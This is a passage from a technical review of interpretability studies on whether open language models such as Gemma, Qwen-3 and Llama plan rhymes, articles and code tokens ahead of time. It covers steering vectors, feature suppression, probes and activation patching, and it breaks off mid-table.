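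Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited explanation did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, which supports their finding with a different method. The replacement may have failed in Opus 4.6 because the plan has its main effect at another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate. Steering may have worked better because it adds to the original state instead of replacing it.

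## Stricter tests of planning in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3

The clearest example of planning in the Haiku experiments came from a single couplet in a closed model. Two studies, one by Nainani and Watts and the other by Hanna and Ameisen, looked for planning in open models, using fixed criteria that they could apply to many prompts. Both found some planning in short, predictable text, but little sign that these smaller models plan a line of verse.

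### Two criteria and a search

Nainani and Watts studied Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders. Like transcoders, these are sparse dictionaries, but they describe a single vector, here an MLP's output, while transcoders imitate the step from input to output. They asked whether a feature active at an earlier token helps the model plan for a later token, y_m, while it predicts its next token, y_n.

The first criterion is that the feature promotes y_m. The researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, w_f, and require y_m to be among the highest-scoring tokens (the top ten in the published examples). The second criterion is causal. They subtract the direction from the hidden state at the feature's token,

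h → h − α w_f

and let the model write the continuation again. The next token must change, at least one token between y_n and y_m must change, and y_m must disappear from the output. If a feature promotes y_m but affects the output only at the last step before y_m, they call it improvisation.

Gemma has about 16,000 features in each of its 26 layers, so testing them all at every token would take far too long. The search narrows them down:

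1. Find the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and token.
2. Keep the combinations that promote some later token, and group those that promote the same one from the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members.
3. Suppress each group at several strengths and check the second criterion.
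4. For the groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest point at which suppression still removes the later token.

The first criterion is weak by itself. If 25,000 combinations each promote ten tokens, that gives 250,000 entries, about the number of tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so an arbitrary later token would appear about once by chance. Nainani and Watts found features that passed both criteria even though nine of each feature's top ten tokens seemed unrelated to the task. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from suppressing the features, but Nainani and Watts report no comparison with unrelated features suppressed at the same strength.

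### The carrot couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Given Haiku's couplet prompt, instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B writes "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met both criteria at any token before "habit".

Nainani and Watts then manually inspected the features behind the prediction of "habit". One group responds to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, combining a sound and a theme when it reached the last word.

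The wording is consistent with this, because "crunchy" suits the carrot but doesn't lead up to "habit" in particular. Haiku, by contrast, wrote "a powerful habit" when researchers suppressed its "rabbit" features. But one couplet is little evidence of how Gemma writes others.

### Planning in Python programs

Planning matters more in code, because one early token can rule out the correct program. Nainani and Watts took 60 short Python problems from a public collection, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, choosing ones that the instruction-tuned model solves. Each problem has a description and a few tests that the program must pass.

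In one problem, the program has to sort pairs such as ("English", 88) by their second value. The model writes

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value of a pair. Without the `key` part, Python would sort the pairs by subject name. After `sorted(marks`, the model therefore has to predict either a comma, which leads to the key, or a closing bracket, which ends the command.

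When the model predicts the comma, a feature that ranks "1" first among all tokens is already active in the first layer, at the word "sorted". The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket and ended the function without writing "1", and the program failed its tests. By the two criteria, the model was planning, because its representation of the later "1" led it to write the comma.

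However, the three required changes aren't independent here. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place for a "1", so suppressing any feature that favours the comma would also remove the "1". The only evidence linking the feature to a plan is its list of top tokens. A swap like the one in the Dallas experiment would be a stronger test. Replacing the features for "1" with features for "0" should leave the comma in place and produce `x[0]`.

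Another problem is to find the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model writes the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, but when the researchers suppressed features for the "2", it wrote the incorrect `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`. They trace this plan back to the word "find" in the instruction. But the model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, and "find" comes before the words that specify which number to find. The feature at "find" therefore can't be a plan for this formula. The paper gives the suppressed token as "2" in the main text but "1" in the appendix.

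The third example is more convincing. The program must form the largest possible number from a list of digits, so 1, 2 and 3 should give 321. The model starts with `digits.sort()`, and a feature for "sort" is active in layer 17 just before this line. When that feature is suppressed, the model starts with `max_num = 0` instead and writes a program that finds the largest single digit. This change from one coherent approach to another is hard to explain as general damage. The plan covers only a short distance ahead, though, since "sort" comes almost immediately after "digits".

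### Cases without a verdict

Nainani and Watts answer "can't say" in two situations. In the first, the later token already appears in the prompt, so the model may be attending to it there. For example, in a program that checks whether numbers are divisible by k, features promote the word "for" several tokens early, and suppressing those features removes the word, but the prompt also contains "for".

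In the second, suppression turns the output into nonsense. When the researchers suppressed features for a minus sign in the largest-number program, the model produced rows of quotation marks. The later token disappeared and the tokens before it changed, as the criteria require, but the rest of the output changed too.

The search labelled 13 of the 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation. It left the other 36 unlabelled, so these figures don't measure how often Gemma plans when it writes code. The model also switches between planning and improvisation within a single program.

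### Before and after instruction tuning

The researchers then gave the 24 labelled problems to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been tuned to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If failures were unrelated to the label, all six would fall among the planning problems only about 1% of the time. But the planning problems may be harder for other reasons. The tuned model's perfect score can't rule this out, because the researchers chose problems that it solves.

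On the tetrahedral problem, the base model's features promote both the correct "2" and a minus sign, and the model writes the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. On the largest-number problem, the base model's features promote "max" instead of "sort", and the model writes the same wrong program that the tuned model wrote when the researchers suppressed "sort".

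Nainani and Watts conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The tetrahedral case is the better evidence because the intervention corrected an answer, and random damage is much more likely to break a program than repair one. The sparse autoencoders came from the base model, so they may describe the tuned model less accurately.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

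Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a natural continuation is "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. They collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an", and tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers report recall for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of sentences calling for "an" in which the model predicts it. Every model had a recall above 80% for "a", but only the largest also exceeded 80% for "an". A second task uses arithmetic, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next word should be "is" because the number after it is 1.

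| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the planned word in "an" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero: always "a" | Very low | Few |
| 4B | Intermediate | Just below chance | Many when right, few when wrong |
| 8B | Intermediate, higher than 4B | Perfect | Many when right, few when wrong |
| 14B | Above 80% | Perfect | Many in both cases |

The small models can work out the answer but don't use it in time to choose the verb. In the dog problem, they write "are" and then give the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

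### Testing the accountant features

In the 14B model's attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the article. They activate features that promote the start of the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". As in Haiku, the features for "accountant" that are active at "is" are the ordinary features for the word.

To test such features across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected those that were active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of their ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On "an" sentences, zeroing the features lowered the probability of the right article and multiplying them raised it sharply, even in the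 4B and 8B models. On "a" sentences, neither change had much effect, presumably because "a" is the default and doesn't require planning. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help.

Features for planned words, such as "accountant", affect the choice of article mostly through later features, including those that promote "an". The researchers tested this because the results could also arise without planning. The direction of the "accountant" feature might happen to resemble the output vector for "an". The feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, and another part of the model would only have to recognise that some article was due. The researchers therefore repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Setting the features to zero then did much less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article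 as often as it raised it.

In another experiment, boosting the same features in the middle of simple children's stories often made the models write the planned word, but they seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features therefore don't promote articles everywhere they are active. The experiment also supports forward planning, since boosting the features caused the models to write the word itself.

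One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression spread over two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen answer that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the same interventions worked. Even so, the planned word in both tasks is only two tokens ahead, the shortest distance that their definition of planning allows.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The same method failed for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". Recall of "la" improved with model size but never passed 60%, and the interventions had almost no effect because few features for the planned noun were active. Those that were active often responded to the English form of the noun, which has no grammatical gender.

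The test worked better in Chinese, where nouns take measure words that come before them and work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, such as one about a bird singing in a cage. In each sentence, they suppressed the features for the expected noun and added those for the noun expected in another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the best.

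This is stronger evidence than ablation, because the output changed to match a particular new plan. Freezing the other features cut the effect by about half. The remaining effect may come from measure words so close in meaning to their nouns that a noun feature promotes them directly.

### Forecasting the noun in smaller models

Kim and Lee found evidence of the same process in three models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters. At the point where a model chooses the article, they fitted a linear map from its hidden state h to the final hidden state one token later, from which the model predicts the noun:

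F(h) = W h + b

In late layers, the noun was among the top five tokens read from F(h) about 90% of the time, far more often than for tokens at random places in the text. They then took the direction d that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds, and used the map in reverse to find the matching direction at the earlier token:

s = Wᵀd / ‖Wᵀd‖

Setting the hidden state's position along s to the average for the other article reversed the model's choice in 84–90% of cases at the best layer.

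This result seems to conflict with the Qwen-3 models of similar size that always write "a". But Kim and Lee used passages from Wikipedia and kept only the places where the model predicted both the article and the noun correctly. The size at which a model starts to plan may therefore depend on how predictable the word is. Their test is also less strict, because they didn't check whether changing the forecast changes the noun. They computed the direction from averages over places with "a" and places with "an", so it may also contain information about the article itself.

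### How Qwen-3 finishes a couplet

To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and let each model write the second line. They computed attribution graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model.

In the larger models, the graphs suggest that the rhyme has little effect on how the second line starts. Near the end of that line, features that typically respond two to four tokens before a line break become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of poetry. The heads copy the rhyme sound from there into the second line, and the model uses it to choose the last word.

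The researchers checked this account by changing the two kinds of line features. Without any changes, every one of these couplets rhymed.

| Features changed | Where | Effect in models above 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| End of line, × 5 | Early in the second line | The line ends too soon |
| End of line, × −5 | After the second line is complete | The line runs on |
| End of line, × −5 | End of the first line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
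| Near the end of a line, × 5 | Early in the second line | A rhyme appears over two tokens early |
| Near the end of a line, × −5 | Throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |

Boosting the near-end features could also make a model rhyme several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In a more targeted test, the researchers redirected five attention heads away from the end of the first line. This reduced rhyming, though less than changing the features did, so the heads carry at least part of the rhyme information.

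### Forward planning without backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen then tried to replace the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added features from another couplet at 7 times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the 14B model rhymes about 60% of the time without steering, and Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

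Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, a steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled one did. But backward planning requires the new words to lead up to the new rhyme, and strong steering could change them for other reasons. To check, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and let the model choose it again:

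| Line the model completes | Steered again? | Rhyme they look for | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | New | About as often as with the steered line |
| Steered | Yes | New | About as often as with the original line |
| Original | No | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered | No | Original | Nearly 60% |

The model didn't find the new rhyme more easily after the steered line than after the original line, though it should have if the steered line had prepared for that rhyme. The researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, and the model always picks its most likely token, so it repeats the original ending when given its own line back. The gap between the last two rows therefore doesn't show that the original line was better suited to the original rhyme.

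The evidence for forward planning could also be explained by improvisation, because a model that improvises still needs the sound of the first line when it reaches the end of the second. Changing that stored sound would change the rhyme whether or not the model planned ahead. According to the graphs, Qwen-3 mostly retrieves the sound near the end of the line, which is closer to improvisation than to Haiku's early choice of "rabbit". The result meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition only because they allow the planned item to be a concept, such as a rhyme sound, as well as a specific word.

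The negative result on backward planning has limits too. Many words share a rhyme sound, and many lines can end with one of them after little preparation, so there may have been little adaptation to detect. The results for the larger models also lean slightly towards backward planning. Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion about small models, using a related test that removes the first line.

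### Short phrases such as "in the night"

In a small minority of the 14B model's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyme word that were active a few tokens before that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". This could be small-scale planning, in which the model chose "in the" because it leads to "night".

They tested such features by boosting them in 100 fragments of children's stories, where the model had no rhyme to complete. Boosting the feature for "night" changed a sentence about a girl who saw a cat and followed it to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a feature for "dream" produced phrases like "a recurring dream".

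An output counted as a success only if it contained the word, made sense up to that point, and had new wording that prepared for the word. Claude judged whether the text made sense, and agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample. The researchers judged the preparation. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three conditions only 10% of the time. If the feature was too strong, the model inserted the word where it didn't belong or repeated it.

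The results show that a feature for an upcoming word can sometimes influence the two or three tokens before that word. Hanna and Ameisen interpret these results cautiously, because the features may simply promote common phrases that end in a certain word.

### Why planning might grow with scale

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning takes a lot of capacity to learn. A model needs a representation of the later word and a separate mechanism for each kind of preparation, because choosing "an" has little in common with leading up to a rhyme. A small model may do better to use its capacity for simpler patterns. This would explain why the ability appears first for articles, which are common in the training text, and later or not at all for couplets.

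Training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it receives a penalty for that token but then continues from the correct "an", so it never has to complete a sentence containing its mistake. Models that train on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, must continue from their own earlier tokens, so they may face more pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen haven't tested this. They did compare base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, and the base models were slightly better at "an" but much worse at "is".

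The trend is based on five models from one family. Some of it could come from the transcoders, if those for the larger models capture planned words better. But the rise in recall doesn't depend on transcoders, and neither does the finding that small models write "there are 1 dog". Jacopin used a different set of transcoders to compare the 0.6B and 1.7B models and found that steering towards a rhyme word had a larger effect in the smaller model. The effects were tiny in both and occurred just before the rhyme, so they are better evidence about steering than about planning.

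### Plans that the criteria could miss

Both sets of criteria rely on features that stand for a recognisable word or sound. Nainani and Watts require the exact later token to be among a feature's top tokens, so they would miss a plan to end on some small animal or on any word that rhymes with "grab it". They also suppress features at only one layer and one token at a time, so a plan stored in several places could still affect the output in each test. Because their dictionaries describe only MLP outputs, they would also miss a plan that attention heads had copied to a token unless an MLP then processed it.

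Hanna and Ameisen's steering may have fallen short of the normal rhyming rate because their rules missed some rhyme features. In Spanish, they can't tell whether the models don't plan or the transcoders lack the relevant features.

Activation patching avoids this problem because it moves a whole hidden state, whatever features it contains. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes patching the standard for showing that a position holds a plan the model uses. Jacopin applied it to Gemma-2-2B with pairs of poems identical except for the last word of the third line. When Jacopin copied the state at the following line break from one poem into the second, at every layer, the second poem's fourth line took the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%.

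A plan spread over many features at the line break would have moved with the state, so Gemma probably doesn't store its rhyme there. But the last word of the third line stayed in place, and the model could still have read the original rhyme from it.

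## Steering rhymes and answers in 23 open models

In most open models, the last word of the first line is a better place to change a rhyme than the line break after it. Maar and colleagues changed the next line's rhyme in all 23 open models they tested by adding one vector to the hidden state at the end of the first line. The models belong to the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and have 1 to 32 billion parameters. The set includes base versions of all but one of the instruction-tuned models.

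The method is cheap because it needs no transcoder. The project's page on Manifund, a funding platform, gives the computing cost as $600 to $800 for all the experiments.

### A vector from two sets of first lines

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme), such as "-ight", "-oat" and "-ing". For each family, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines, and used 85 to compute vectors and 20 for testing. In some families too many lines ended in the same word, so they replaced those families' training lines with five ending in each of 17 words. They then steered between 20 ordered pairs of families, for example from "-ird" to "-ight".

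The steering vector at a given layer and token is

s = 1.5 (h̄_target − h̄_source)

where h̄ is the mean hidden state over a family's training lines. While the model reads a test line from the source family, the researchers add s at that one token, and the model then writes the second line as usual. A factor of 1 would move the average source state exactly onto the target average. Factors of 1.5 or 2 worked more consistently, perhaps because they make up for errors in the estimated means. The most capable models needed only a few training lines, sometimes a single pair.

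Averaging cancels most of what varies from line to line and leaves what differs between the families, which should mainly be the sound. Other differences survive too. For example, the vector may also carry a topic, because lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" are probably more often about darkness than lines that end in "boat" and "coat".

Vectors other than mean differences can also steer rhymes. In Gemma2 9B, steering with the difference between a sparse feature for "-ight" and one for "-eep" produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. The researchers preferred mean differences because they didn't have to tune the steering strength for each case.

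For each model and pair, the researchers tried steering at every layer, at both the last word and the line break, and used the combination of layer and position with the largest intended effect. If they chose it using the test lines, the reported rates are slightly too high. Steering at the last word may change the model's record of what it has read rather than a plan for what it will write.

### From "every trick" to "sun and rain"

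For example, given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "rain", it ended the line with "enduring sun and rain" instead.

The first measure is how often the second line ends with a word from the target rhyme family. For each pair, the researchers sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, 1,000 in total, and compared the rate with how often the unsteered model rhymes with the first line. They count successful steering as evidence of forward planning.

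The second measure is meant to capture backward planning. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model complete "And stood for years, enduring sun and". The model can no longer get the rhyme sound from the first line, so if it still writes an "-ain" word, the rest of the second line must make that ending more likely. A model that didn't use the rhyme until the last word would produce an "-ain" word here only by chance.

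To estimate chance, they counted how often the model completed a line with a word from one of the other families. Let r_ij be the share of lines written for family i that the model completes with a word from family j. Averaged over the ten families, the two quantities are

regeneration rate = (1/10) Σ_i r_ii

chance level = (1/90) Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) r_ij

Some endings, such as "-ight", are common in any verse. Every rhyme family has equal weight in both averages, so these endings raise both by the same amount and don't distort the comparison.

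The regeneration rate can distinguish rhymes that the rest of the line sets up from rhymes that the model seems to force at the end. Gemma2 9B's other attempts at the brick couplet include "impervious to trick" and "a testament to stick", and few readers would guess those last words from the rest of the line. After a first line ending in "weep", the same model writes "secrets they gently keep", where "secrets" makes "keep" easy to predict. So the model may prepare for some rhymes and improvise others.

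### What else could bring the rhyme back

A stock phrase can raise the regeneration rate with very little planning. "Rain" is a likely word after "sun and" in any text. A model that started preparing the rhyme only three words before the end could pick the whole phrase and get the same score as if it had built the line around "rain" from the start. It would still be preparing the rhyme, but over the short distance that Hanna and Ameisen saw in phrases such as "in the night".

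The topic of the first line is a more serious problem. A first line about a bird's wing is likely to be followed by a line about birds, which might well end in "sing" even if no rhyme were required. The chance level doesn't correct for this, because it comes from couplets on other topics. One could measure the effect by asking the model to continue the same first lines without rhyming and counting how often the second line still ends in a word from the rhyme family.

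Steering removes part of the problem because it changes only the vector and keeps the first line the same. If the second line then favours the target family, the first line's topic can't be the reason, although the topic in the vector still could be.

In the related test by Hanna and Ameisen, steered lines did not favour the new rhyme. But the first line and the steering were still present when the model chose the last word, which gave it a strong cue for the new rhyme whichever line it was completing. That cue could hide a modest amount of preparation. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive to preparation, but also to stock phrases and topic. I think the two results are compatible if the model prepares for the rhyme only a little, or only near the end of the line.

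### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Every model's regeneration rate was above chance. Steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, except in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, where it worked much less well. Models also regenerated the target rhyme family from steered lines nearly as often as they regenerated the original family from unsteered lines. In Gemma3 27B, this held for individual rhyme families as well as on average.

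Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than their base versions. The planning measures followed the same pattern. Despite its small size, the instruction-tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, and slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B.

Differences in how models split words into tokens seem to explain little of the gap between model families. About 70% of the rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma models, compared with 51% in Llama and Qwen, but the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. That result also makes it unlikely that steering works by swapping a word ending shared by a whole rhyme family. Differences in tokens can't explain the trends with model size and tuning, because models in the same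 family split words the same way.

The trend in regeneration is harder to interpret because the researchers computed the rate over all second lines, including those that did not originally rhyme. Suppose two models prepare equally well for the rhymes they produce, so that regeneration restores the rhyme in half of their rhyming lines. If one model rhymes 90% of the time and the other 40%, their rates will be about 45% and 20%, ignoring chance. A higher rate in a larger model may therefore reflect better rhyming rather than more planning.

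### How early steering changes the line

Maar and colleagues also measured where in the second line the vector has an effect. They gave the model its own unsteered couplet and compared its predictions at each token with and without steering. Since the text is the same in both runs, an early change can't build up through different wording. They recorded whether the most likely token changed and whether the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence was above 1. For the unsteered probabilities P and the steered probabilities Q, this is

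D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. In one couplet from Gemma3 27B, steered from "-ee" to "-ight", the most likely token after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", although the divergence was still below 1. It passed 1 at a later comma.

Larger models had more changed predictions per line, but the first change came at a similar point in models of all sizes. An early change isn't always an advantage. On prompts where models rhymed reliably, earlier changes were not associated with better rhymes, and some models wrote the rhyme word before the line should have ended.

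These measures show that the vector affects the middle of the line, but they don't show that the new words lead up to the new rhyme. A random vector of the same size would also change some predictions. The regeneration rate is therefore more relevant evidence for backward planning.

### Steering towards one word

In Haiku, the plan included specific words such as "rabbit". To test whether open models also plan specific words, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They looked for first lines after which the model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time, and found only a few. They built a steering vector from those lines and added it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

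Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. The comparison is tentative because they document only one test line, but it is consistent with smaller models storing a sound without having chosen a word.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the answer

Maar and colleagues then applied the method to short questions. They paired 20 nouns so that one noun in each pair starts with a vowel and the other with a consonant, such as "elephant" with "whale" and "airport" with "hospital". For each noun, they used 18 questions with that noun as the obvious answer, 13 to compute the vectors and five to test them. They also wrote neutral questions that either noun in a pair could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Before each question, they gave two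 examples ("a bicycle" and "an airplane") to show the model that it should answer with an article and a noun.

When the researchers steered the models towards "whale" on a question whose answer was "elephant", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Steering in the other direction had the opposite effect. This happened in all 23 models. The researchers count it as backward planning because the article changed before the noun appeared.

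The nouns themselves were harder to change. When a question had an obvious answer, steering toward another noun produced that noun far less often than questions about it did. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that the planned answer is spread over several tokens and layers, so changing it in one place leaves the rest intact. If the original answer is "elephant", the other words in the question also still point to an elephant, and the model can use them when it answers.

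The steering vector weakens the article test because the elephant and whale questions differ in the article that comes next as well as in their answers. If the model already favours "an" at the token where the researchers steer, the vector will contain that preference and could change the article and the noun separately. Hanna and Ameisen checked for a similar shortcut in Qwen-3 by freezing the other features. The article might even influence the noun, since "elephant" no longer fits once the model has written "a".

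### One key or three

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B, similar to the "is" and "are" task for Qwen-3, addresses this last possibility. It uses questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer starts with "Now there". The researchers wrote 40 questions with the answer 1 and 40 with the answer 3, and for each question they steered the model towards the other answer at the question mark.

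| | Answer is 1 | Answer is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verb without steering | 97.5% | 100% |
| Right number without steering | 98.4% | 100% |
| Steering produces the other verb | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| Steering produces the other number | 0% | 9.0% |

On the question about the keys, the effect was much larger than average. Steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. To test whether the verb alone had changed the number, the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The vector must therefore have influenced the number other than through the verb alone. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that the model used a planned "1" to choose "is".

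Steering in the other direction, from 1 to 3, fits this account less well because it changed the verb in about half the cases but never the number. If the verb depended on the planned number and steering had replaced that number, "3" should have appeared at least sometimes. The vector seems to have acted on the verb without changing the answer, which is consistent with the shortcut in the article test.

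### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the line break in layer 27 to find out how a stored rhyme reaches the words of the second line. A change to one token's state can reach later tokens only through attention, so some attention heads in the following layers had to transmit the steering effect. Two heads, L30H3 and L31H15, transmitted most of it.

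The researchers picked points around the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next token. They then ran the model without steering, but gave these two heads the outputs they have under steering. They measured the logit of the first token of the steered ending minus that of the original ending. The share of the effect that the two heads recover is

(patched − unsteered) / (steered − unsteered)

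| Original ending | Steered ending | Unsteered | Steered | Heads patched | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

A positive number means the model gives the steered ending the higher probability. The two heads were enough to make the steered ending more likely in the first three examples but not in the last. Patching the MLPs in layers 30 to 39, which turn the heads' output into predictions of particular words, recovered almost all of the effect.

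Both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They do so throughout the second line, but significantly affect the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end. Qwen-3 similarly retrieves the rhyme sound as the line nears its end. This pattern also suggests that the model prepares a few words, like the endings in the table, rather than the whole line.

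Four examples from one model are weak grounds for generalising, especially as the researchers chose points where steering had a large effect. The heads are also specific to rhyme and contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head, L39H13, seems to matter most. Gemma2 9B therefore doesn't appear to have a general planning circuit.

### Whether planning is universal from one billion parameters

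Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" that appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters, which is smaller than researchers had thought. They acknowledge that the evidence is weaker in the smaller models. The claim also depends on their loose definition of planning, which doesn't require the model to choose a word or to prepare for it early in the line.

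The results cover two kinds of task and models from three companies, so "universal" is a strong word for them. The original list of models on Manifund also included Llama 3.3 70B, which is not in the published results. *Where's the Plan?* partly fills this gap by repeating the steering in Llama-3.1-70B with the same factor of 1.5, and finds that steering works at the last word.

A result from Gemma 2 2B seems to conflict with the claim. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steering with mean differences between rhyme groups never produced the target rhyme in 2,520 attempts covering 120 pairs and seven strengths. But those experiments added the vector at the final token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, rather than at the end of the preceding line. The rhyme might be easier to change where the model first stores it than where the model uses it. The revised paper no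 longer presents transcoders as necessary for steering a rhyme in general, only as the one approach that worked among those it tested.

Maar and colleagues don't know whether other models also rely on so few heads to carry the rhyme. They also don't know whether Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the two models that respond strongly to steering at the line break, plan better because they use that token.

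## Where the rhyme is held: the last word or the line break

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. A model that has just read the last word would represent its sound whether or not it was planning anything. A line break has no sound, so if its hidden state determines the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line.

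In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes, then activation patching.

### Probes for the rhyme word

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then fitted a linear probe for each layer and token position to predict the model's rhyme word, using 1,000 couplets for fitting and 200 for testing.

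The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. Hidden states might predict words that far ahead in any text, so Ma and Rui fitted the same kind of probe to 1,200 passages from the Pile. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequencies. On couplets, the probes at the line break did far better.

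This control rules out a general ability to predict eight tokens ahead. But the first line of a couplet narrows down the last word of the second, so a probe that detects "fright" can predict "night" even if the model has not planned it. As with the animal stories, a stricter baseline would predict the word from the text alone, in this case from the last word of the first line.

A probe at the line break did better than one at the first word of the second line, even though the first word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap between the two positions, measured at the layer where it was largest, rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear gap, but in the models with up to 8 billion parameters it could have been zero. Picking the layer with the largest gap exaggerates all these figures somewhat, which matters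 most for the small ones.

The line break may also hold rhyme information that the model never uses. If attention heads at the line break happen to attend to the last word, they will copy its sound there whether or not it affects later tokens. Patching can test whether it does.

### Patching five pairs of couplets

For patching, Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line. One line ends in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear", and both prompts continue with "and hoped that". While a model read the "fright" version, the researchers replaced its hidden state at one token and one layer with the state from the "fear" version. After a successful patch, one model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The other pairs are doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. For each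 layer and position, the researchers sampled 20 lines per pair, 100 in total, and counted how many rhymed with the word from the other prompt.

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word works well in the early layers, but its effect drops sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at layer 33, where 63% of the lines take the new rhyme. Patching a token at one layer changes only what later layers can read from it. By layer 33, the second line depends mostly on the rhyme at the line break, and changing the last word comes too late. The researchers call this shift a handoff. Gemma's tokenizer puts a separate comma token between the two positions, and patching the comma has almost no effect.

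No other model behaved this way. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the researchers replaced a token's state at every layer at once:

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
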